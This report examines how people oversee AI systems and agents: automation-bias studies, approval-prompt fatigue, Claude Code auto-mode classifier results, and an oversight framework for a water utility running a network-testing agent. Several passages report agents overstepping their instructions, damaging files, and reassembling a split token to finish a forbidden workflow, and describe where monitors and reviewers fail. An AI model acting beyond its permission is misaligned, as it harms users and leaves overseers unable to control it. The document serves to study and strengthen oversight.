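In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points lower than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, 17 points higher than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

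More recent trials with doctors fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors working with language models. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve diagnoses. In the second, it improved decisions about patient care but made the doctors slower. In the third, from 2026, AI advice did improve diagnoses, whether it came before or after the doctor's own opinion. None of the three found that a doctor with a model reliably beat the model alone.

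This is discouraging for anyone who oversees a system that performs better than she does, an increasingly common situation. However, average accuracy treats all errors alike. A clerk who wrongly holds up four invoices but stops one transfer that would have emptied the company's account lowers the system's accuracy, yet she saves the company far more than her mistakes cost. Results also varied across the pooled experiments by far more than chance can explain. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so the analysis provides little evidence about other arrangements. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and these showed a small gain that could be due to chance.

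### Overseers and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct an AI that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public to play job or loan applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The researchers then trained models to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while the "fair" models ignored both characteristics.

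Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

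The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, they favoured men, so they adopted the model's discrimination instead of correcting it.

They did so even though they ignored most of the advice. When the AI rated one applicant two points above the other, they still chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The two findings are compatible because a small but consistent influence on thousands of choices is enough to change who gets hired. The professionals resisted good and bad advice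 equally, whereas an overseer has to resist bad advice more.

The experiment is limited because it used an adding task instead of a real job and paid participants only about five or six euros on average. It also rewarded them for picking the best performer, regardless of fairness, and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones (about 91% against 84.5%, though the researchers didn't check this on separate data). But real employers often reward their staff in the same way, and professionals in follow-up interviews said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

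Automation bias seems to depend on who the participants are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online crowdworkers who had no stake in the result, and people who earn more by finishing faster have little reason to check the AI's output. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real work, and all four studies that found none were of this kind.

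The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. If a pathologist misjudges a slide and the AI makes the same mistake, the AI may not have influenced her. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

### People checking agents

Overseeing an agent means checking a long series of actions rather than a single piece of advice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants supervised several tasks at once using the ordinary display, which lists every step. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In an attempt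 at a food order, the agent's log recorded that three items had been added, and the participant believed it, although only two were in the basket.

The researchers then built a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (g = 0.85). Those who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's approach was reasonable. With only 12 people per study, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the rise in confidence suggests that how much users like a display may be a poor guide to how well it helps them catch errors.

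In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

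Overreaching actions went through most often in the group with standing rules, at about 60%, compared with about 40% when people approved each action and 46% with the automated reviewer. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. They saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average instead of 18), but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting rules. The groups differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show why people with their own rules approved more.

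The largest test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. In August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead, instead of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

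The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation for the drop, though the testers who reach their fiftieth prompt may also be the ones who click fastest.

The published counts also suggest that adding a person to the classifier would have made little difference, contrary to the common idea that the two together are much safer than either alone. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier let through, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so their mistakes weren't independent, and both apparently had trouble with the same commands.

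The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Automation bias is usually strongest in these conditions, so 13.6% may be too low for a developer protecting her own database. Yan's participants, who were asked to approve each action, stopped about 60% of the overreach. But seven of their 18 actions were bad, and they had just practised judging examples. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones, which is closer to real work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, finds it credible that constant confirmation prompts wear people out, but he points to the 11% that the classifier missed and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

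The classifier did worse in an earlier test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. The 52 cases include only misconduct that somebody noticed. Anthropic says that auto mode can't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

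### Explanations, pauses and accountability

Explanations are the most popular remedy but one of the least successful. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The hiring and banking professionals saw how each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade, but still adopted the AI's preference for men. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard bad advice even after several rounds with an explanation of the algorithm.

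According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), however, explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out. For example, if an AI concludes that a contract forbids subletting, a reader can check this by reading the clause it cites, but not by reading a list of numerical weights.

A better-supported remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Both *Trusting the Tool* and Green cite evidence that this helps. It takes up most of the time the AI was supposed to save, so it makes more sense for a sample of benefit claims than for all of them. A person reviewing an agent's commands can't judge one before seeing it, but she could list in advance which files the task should touch and compare that list with what the agent asks for.

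A forced pause before the "approve" button works is easier to implement, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers use the time to check the command. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the research on time pressure and automation bias as ambiguous, with results that may depend on the task. A pause probably helps a hurried reviewer who knows what to check, but not one who can't understand the command.

Making it easier for people to disagree with an AI looks more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work.

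Accountability could improve or weaken oversight, depending on what people have to answer for. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override, and Green thinks researchers should evaluate this practice. Because such a rule can discourage justified overrides, a manager could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those that accept the AI's recommendation. Paying people by results isn't enough on its own, since the hiring and banking professionals earned no more with an AI than without one. They also got no feedback on which of their choices were wrong.

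Planting errors among real requests is another possible remedy. Airports project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, partly to keep screeners alert. Anthropic planted dangerous commands only to measure its testers. Nobody told them about the planted commands or how they had done, so the experiment doesn't show whether people catch more dangerous commands when they know some requests are tests.

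### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Outside the laboratory, users choose how closely to supervise AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when it still asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to fully automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions.

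Experienced users also interrupted more, stopping Claude in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work by Claude.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude classified the reasons, so these shares are approximate.

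Watching an agent may also replace careful approval of its requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watched an agent and interrupted it when needed reviewed its requests less closely. Only 20% of the developers in that study logged or audited their agents' actions, so the others would have trouble finding out later what they had missed.

Anthropic has less detailed data on agents that other companies build with its models. In a sample of almost a million actions by these agents, 73% appeared to have some human involvement and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If that holds, a company that required approval only for irreversible actions would ask its staff to review about eight actions in every 1,000. But close to half of the sample was software engineering, where developers can undo most changes. Human involvement was less common in the most complex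 tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest (87%), although mistakes in complex tasks are usually harder to spot.

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered programs like Python that can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

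*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt lacked information the user needed. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. These counts don't measure how risky automatic approval is, because the reports don't include sessions in which nothing went wrong.

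Sometimes even a full description of a command isn't enough to show that it's harmful, as when OpenAI's model split up a token and reassembled it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may be harmful because of something outside the action itself.

### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, while acknowledging that most of the prompts are probably safe. The number alone can't settle this. If b is the share of requests that deserve refusal, s the share of those that a reviewer refuses, and f the share of good requests that she refuses, then

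approval rate = 1 − bs − (1 − b)f

Very different reviewers can have the same rate. Suppose each of the three in the table handles 10,000 requests.

| Reviewer | Requests that deserve refusal | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 300 | 300 | 0 | 97% |
| Inattentive | 300 | 41 | 259 | 97% |
| Attentive, with a safer agent | 20 | 20 | 280 | 97% |

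The inattentive reviewer catches about the same share of bad requests as Anthropic's testers did. The reviewer with the safer agent catches every bad request, but also refuses 280 harmless ones because she wants the work done differently. A 97% approval rate would prove that reviewers miss bad requests only if more than 3% of requests deserved refusal, and nobody has published what share of Claude Code's requests do.

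Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Anthropic cites this as evidence that users read plans more carefully than they read commands. They probably do, since developers can judge a plan from their own knowledge of the project. But people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous plan.

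A comparison of real sessions is also inconclusive. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in what they were working on. If the safety systems raise more false alarms about auto mode sessions, that would also lower auto mode's percentage, even if it causes just as much harm.

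### Four measures of a reviewer

To find out whether reviewers are doing their job, an organisation needs to know what share of bad actions they stop, what share of good actions they stop, how long they take, and how these measures change over a shift. The first measure is useless without the second, because a reviewer who refuses everything stops every bad action.

In an experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic measured the share of dangerous commands they refused and how it changed over a session. It didn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or how long they took. Anthropic did report that its classifier stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous. At the published rates, the classifier would stop about 18 of the dangerous requests and 40 harmless ones. Reviewers like the testers would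 stop about three of the dangerous requests and an unknown number of harmless ones.

Yan comes closest to reporting all four measures, giving the share of overreach blocked, the share of required actions completed and the total time spent. But eighteen actions are too few to show much about fatigue. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured both accuracy and time; had they measured only time, they might have presented the faster display as a clear success. The usage data on approvals and interruptions provide none of the four measures, because nobody established which actions were bad.

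An organisation can obtain the first measure by planting bad requests, as long as the software displays them without running them. Anthropic planted one per tester, which is enough to assess the group but not any individual tester. To compare one reviewer's first hour with her last, a manager would need about 50 planted requests from each. Even then, each rate could be off by up to 14 percentage points, so only a large decline would be detectable. The manager could spread the requests over several weeks, since too many in one day would make bad requests seem common and probably make the reviewer more alert.

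## A worked framework for one organisation

Suppose a regional water utility that supplies 200,000 people wants an AI agent to look for flaws in its own computer network. The case is realistic. In June 2026 Anthropic gave 150 more organisations, some of them in the water sector, access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

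The utility's office network holds email, billing and the customer website. A separate control network runs the pumps and the chlorine dosing. The agent may test the office network up to the firewall between the two, but not the control network, where a mistake could affect drinking water. Anthropic also reserves attacks on critical infrastructure for its Specialized Access tier.

Six people work in security. Three run the agent and need Red Team Access, because they attack the utility's systems. To get it, the utility has to provide evidence, including its listing in a sector registry. The other three have Defense Access, which Anthropic says suits most operators of critical infrastructure.

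| Part | Rule | Person answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Users and tier | Three named testers with Red Team Access, three other staff with Defense Access, in separate workspaces | Head of security |
| Permitted purposes | Finding and confirming flaws in the utility's own office network, under a written order for each test | IT director |
| Reachable data | Listed addresses and dummy customer accounts; no route to the control network | Network manager |
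| Log fields | User, instruction, tier, model version, full command and reply, approver and what the approver saw, resulting changes | Systems administrator |
| Log retention | 13 months, or until any incident or appeal is closed | Data protection officer |
| Alert handling | Traffic towards the control network stops the agent automatically; a person checks other severe alerts within 15 minutes | Duty manager |
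| Approval gates | Changes to live systems, use of any password the agent finds, opening of real customer records | Operations manager |
| Audit schedule | 300 random records and the address list every month; an outside audit every year | Head of internal audit |

The testers aren't responsible for approvals, logs or audits, because they want the agent to finish its work. Keeping records for thirteen months lets the outside auditor examine a full year. A log of successful attacks also shows the utility's weaknesses, so a public utility has to be able to keep it confidential. *New York’s New Water Systems and Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations* (Copeland, Spencer and Ryan, 2026) reports that New York changed its freedom-of-information rules to allow this when it adopted cybersecurity rules for water systems.

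### Ten hours of review a day

The agent might take 20,000 actions each working day, most of them harmless, such as loading a page of the customer website. If 1% need approval and each approval takes three minutes, reviewers need ten hours a day to handle the 200 requests. Two people can do that at five hours each. Running the agent at weekends too would raise the weekly total from 50 hours to 70 and probably require a third reviewer, so the utility runs it only on weekdays.

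Assume also that the gate flags 90% of dangerous actions and that reviewers refuse 60% of the flagged ones, about the rate at which Yan's participants stopped overreach when each action needed their approval. Out of 100 dangerous actions, the gate misses 10, the reviewers approve 36, and the utility stops 54 before they happen (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54). The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Reviewer-hours a day | Dangerous actions stopped in advance |
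|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10 | 54% |
| 40,000 actions a day | 20 | 54% |
| 2% of actions need approval | 20 | 54% |
| One minute per approval | 3.3 | 54% |
| Gate flags 70% | 10 | 42% |
| Gate flags 99% | 10 | 59% |
| Reviewers refuse 90% | 10 | 81% |
| Reviewers refuse 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | 10 | 12% |

Better reviewers would help far more than a better gate, because reviewers account for 36 of the 46 misses. Even a perfect gate would raise the result only to 60%.

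The assumptions affect one another. Reviewers who spend one minute on a request instead of three will probably refuse fewer dangerous ones, so the 54% in that row is optimistic. A gate that sends 2% of actions to reviewers may catch more dangerous actions, but if the utility still has only ten reviewer-hours, reviewers can spend only a minute and a half on each request.

Nearly half of the dangerous actions get past approval even with the original figures, so the utility can't rely on approvals to protect the water supply. It relies mainly on the firewall. Because the agent is good at finding ways through firewalls, the utility also stops it automatically if any traffic heads for the control network.

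Multiplying 90% by 60% is exact if the utility measured the 60% on dangerous actions that its gate had flagged. If it instead tested the reviewers separately, on a full range of planted commands, multiplying assumes that the two failures are independent, so that reviewers do equally well on commands the gate flags and commands it misses. Suppose reviewers would refuse 60 of 100 planted commands and the gate misses ten. The utility stops 60 if reviewers would have approved all ten missed commands, but only 50 if they would have refused all ten.

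Alert software that detects half of all dangerous actions would catch 23 of the 46 that got through if its failures were independent of the other safeguards' failures, but it might catch none if it misses the same disguised commands they did.

### Removing one part at a time

Suppose the utility hands its maintenance server over to a contractor, but nobody removes the server from the list of permitted addresses. The agent finds an old password that still works and asks to log in. A reviewer who can see that the server now belongs to someone else should refuse.

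If the utility had access tiers but no logs, it would know after a break-in that one of three testers had been running the agent. It wouldn't know which one, what instruction the tester gave, or what the agent did on the contractor's server. Anthropic might still have the prompts, but they wouldn't prove what changed on the server.

If the utility kept logs but didn't audit them, perhaps nobody would look at the evidence, and the utility might first hear of the break-in from the contractor. Alerts might not help, since the agent used a valid password at a permitted address. The monthly audit compares the address list with the current owners, so it could find the mistake before the agent exploited it.

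Even if the auditor found the outdated address in March, the agent could still log in to the server in June if the network manager was busy and nobody could make him correct the list. The utility's framework therefore suspends the agent if a serious finding remains uncorrected after ten working days.

If the reviewer's screen shows the server's address but not its owner, a dangerous request looks routine and human approval fails to stop it. Suppose a third of dangerous requests lack a fact that reviewers need, and reviewers approve all of these but still refuse 60% of the rest. Their overall refusal rate for dangerous requests falls from 60% to 40%, and the share of dangerous actions that the utility stops in advance falls from 54% to 36%.

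### What happens after a breach

A suspension is temporary and easy to reverse, so it should require little evidence. Anyone on duty at the utility may suspend the agent. The suspension must cancel the agent's passwords and permissions as well as stop the program, because a process the agent started on another machine could otherwise keep running.

Revocation ends a person's or an agent's permission, so it needs a finding and written reasons. A tester who deliberately added the contractor's server to the list would lose his access, but one who relied on an outdated list probably shouldn't.

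The utility should notify the contractor on the day it discovers the login, even if it doesn't yet know what the agent did, because the contractor can change the password immediately. It may also have to notify the AI provider and the authorities.

An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision, with a deadline for an answer. At the utility, the chief operating officer has five working days to answer an appeal. The tester keeps his other duties in the meantime, but his access stays suspended.

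Before restoring the agent's access, the utility corrects the address list and repeats the login attempt against a dummy server to check that the new controls stop it. The IT director and the operations manager must both agree to the restart, so the testers can't switch the agent back on on their own authority.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI withdraw access

The provider can also withdraw the utility's access. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend a customer that it reasonably believes has broken its rules. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore service once the customer has fixed the problem, but accepts no liability for losses. Members of the Cyber Verification Program have less protection, since Anthropic can withdraw their access at its "sole discretion" and promises them neither notice nor restoration.

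OpenAI's contracts differ in a similar way. Under its general business agreement of May 2025, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend a single offending user, and steps in itself if the customer doesn't do so promptly. It also promises reasonable efforts to keep emergency suspensions narrow. But the *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* lets OpenAI end a member's special access at its sole discretion, without a refund. Members must report suspected misuse immediately and, if someone misuses their access, cover other people's claims against OpenAI without the usual limit on liability. The addendum exempts government bodies that can't legally accept that liability term, so a city-owned utility might be exempt. A private utility should probably consult its insurer before signing.

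A banned Anthropic user can appeal by logging in and filling out a form, and a member of a suspended organisation can click "Request a review". OpenAI asks users to appeal through the link in its notice or an online form, and to include their account numbers and explain what they were doing. Neither company promises an answer by a particular date.

Daybreak is stricter. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Users who lose access because of weak account security don't automatically regain it when they fix their settings. OpenAI also removed some individual Blue users' access because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised, but those users had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

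A mistaken suspension can interrupt a whole company's work. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, whose 60 employees relied on Claude every day, without specifying which rule the company had supposedly broken. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was a false alarm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). The utility could postpone a security test for 15 hours, but not its response to an attack, so it should keep other tools ready for emergencies and practise using them.

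Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals (Anthropic, 2026). In the previous six months, it overturned only 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, about 3%. Either more of the later bans were mistaken or the reviewers became more lenient. The figures don't show how many bans were wrong, because fewer than 4% of banned users appealed. They also cover accounts of every kind, so they are weak evidence of how Anthropic treats vetted security teams.

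### Stanford's framework

Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* classifies the AI systems the university uses by how serious a failure would be and by whether they serve one person, work inside the university or deal with outsiders. Staff can deploy low- and moderate-risk systems themselves after completing a checklist, unless Stanford hasn't approved the supplier. High-risk systems also need an assessment by the privacy and security offices.

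The utility's agent would probably count as a high-risk internal agent. Stanford would require it to have its own identity, separate from any employee's, and the owner or the security office must be able to revoke that identity in a single action. The logs must link each action to the agent, the person accountable for it, and the versions of the model and prompt. Stanford also requires a tested kill switch and a review of the agent's permissions every three months.

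The utility should copy Stanford's rule that a new tool, new data, a different model or a near miss sends a system back for review. It should also copy the rule that reviewers who reject a system must document the reason and what the applicant has to fix. The self-service checklist is less useful to the utility because it suits a university with many harmless AI tools, not a single agent that attacks networks.

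For this purpose, the main thing missing from Stanford's framework is a limit on reviewers' workload. Under the framework, people should keep making the important decisions, but it doesn't specify which of an agent's actions need approval or how long a reviewer should have. A department could meet the framework's written requirements and still have one employee handle 200 approval requests an hour.

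### What a smaller utility could drop

Ten hours of review on each of 250 working days makes 2,500 hours a year. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $60, the utility spends $150,000 a year on approvals alone, which a small utility could hardly afford. The Record's *New York cyber regulations for water organizations to take effect in 2027* reports that the state's water utilities will need cybersecurity training and incident response plans. When the state proposed the rules, The Record reported, officials estimated that cybersecurity would cost systems serving 3,300 to 50,000 people up to $150,000 a year in total.

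New York has set aside $2.5 million to help. According to the New York Rural Water Association's *New Cybersecurity Requirements*, a utility can receive up to $50,000 for an assessment and up to $100,000 for improvements. If every applicant received both in full, the money would cover 16 utilities.

A small utility should drop continuous testing first. If it ran the agent for one working week every three months, review would take 200 hours and cost $12,000 a year. But a flaw that appeared just after one test could go unnoticed until the next. Instead of a yearly outside audit, the utility and a neighbouring one could also check each other's logs. This is cheaper but less independent, since each might be lenient with the other.

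The organisation should keep the log, which costs very little to store. At 10 kilobytes per action, 20,000 actions take up 200 megabytes, so 20 days of testing would fit on a cheap memory stick. It should also keep the list of permitted addresses and the power to stop the agent, which are inexpensive too and prevent some of the worst mistakes.

A utility that can't spare anyone to review approvals shouldn't run the agent. It could instead hire a testing firm, which Anthropic expects to apply for access itself. The utility would still have to define the scope and should ask for a copy of the log. It may also benefit from tests at larger utilities, because Anthropic now lets organisations with Mythos share what they find. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* describes a letter from Congressman Josh Gottheimer, who argued that a large organisation should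 be free to warn smaller ones that run the same systems.
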